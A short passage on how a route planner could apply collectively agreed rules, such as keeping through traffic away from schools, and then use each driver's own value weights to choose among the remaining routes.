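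A route planner could use both kinds of judgement. Residents, drivers and the city could agree on rules for every route, such as keeping through traffic away from schools at certain hours. The planner could then choose among the remaining routes using each driver's value weights. These weights are a reasonable way to choose between a faster road and a greener one, because the driver bears most of the difference in time, but a poor way to decide how much danger she may impose on schoolchildren, who had no part in choosing her weights.
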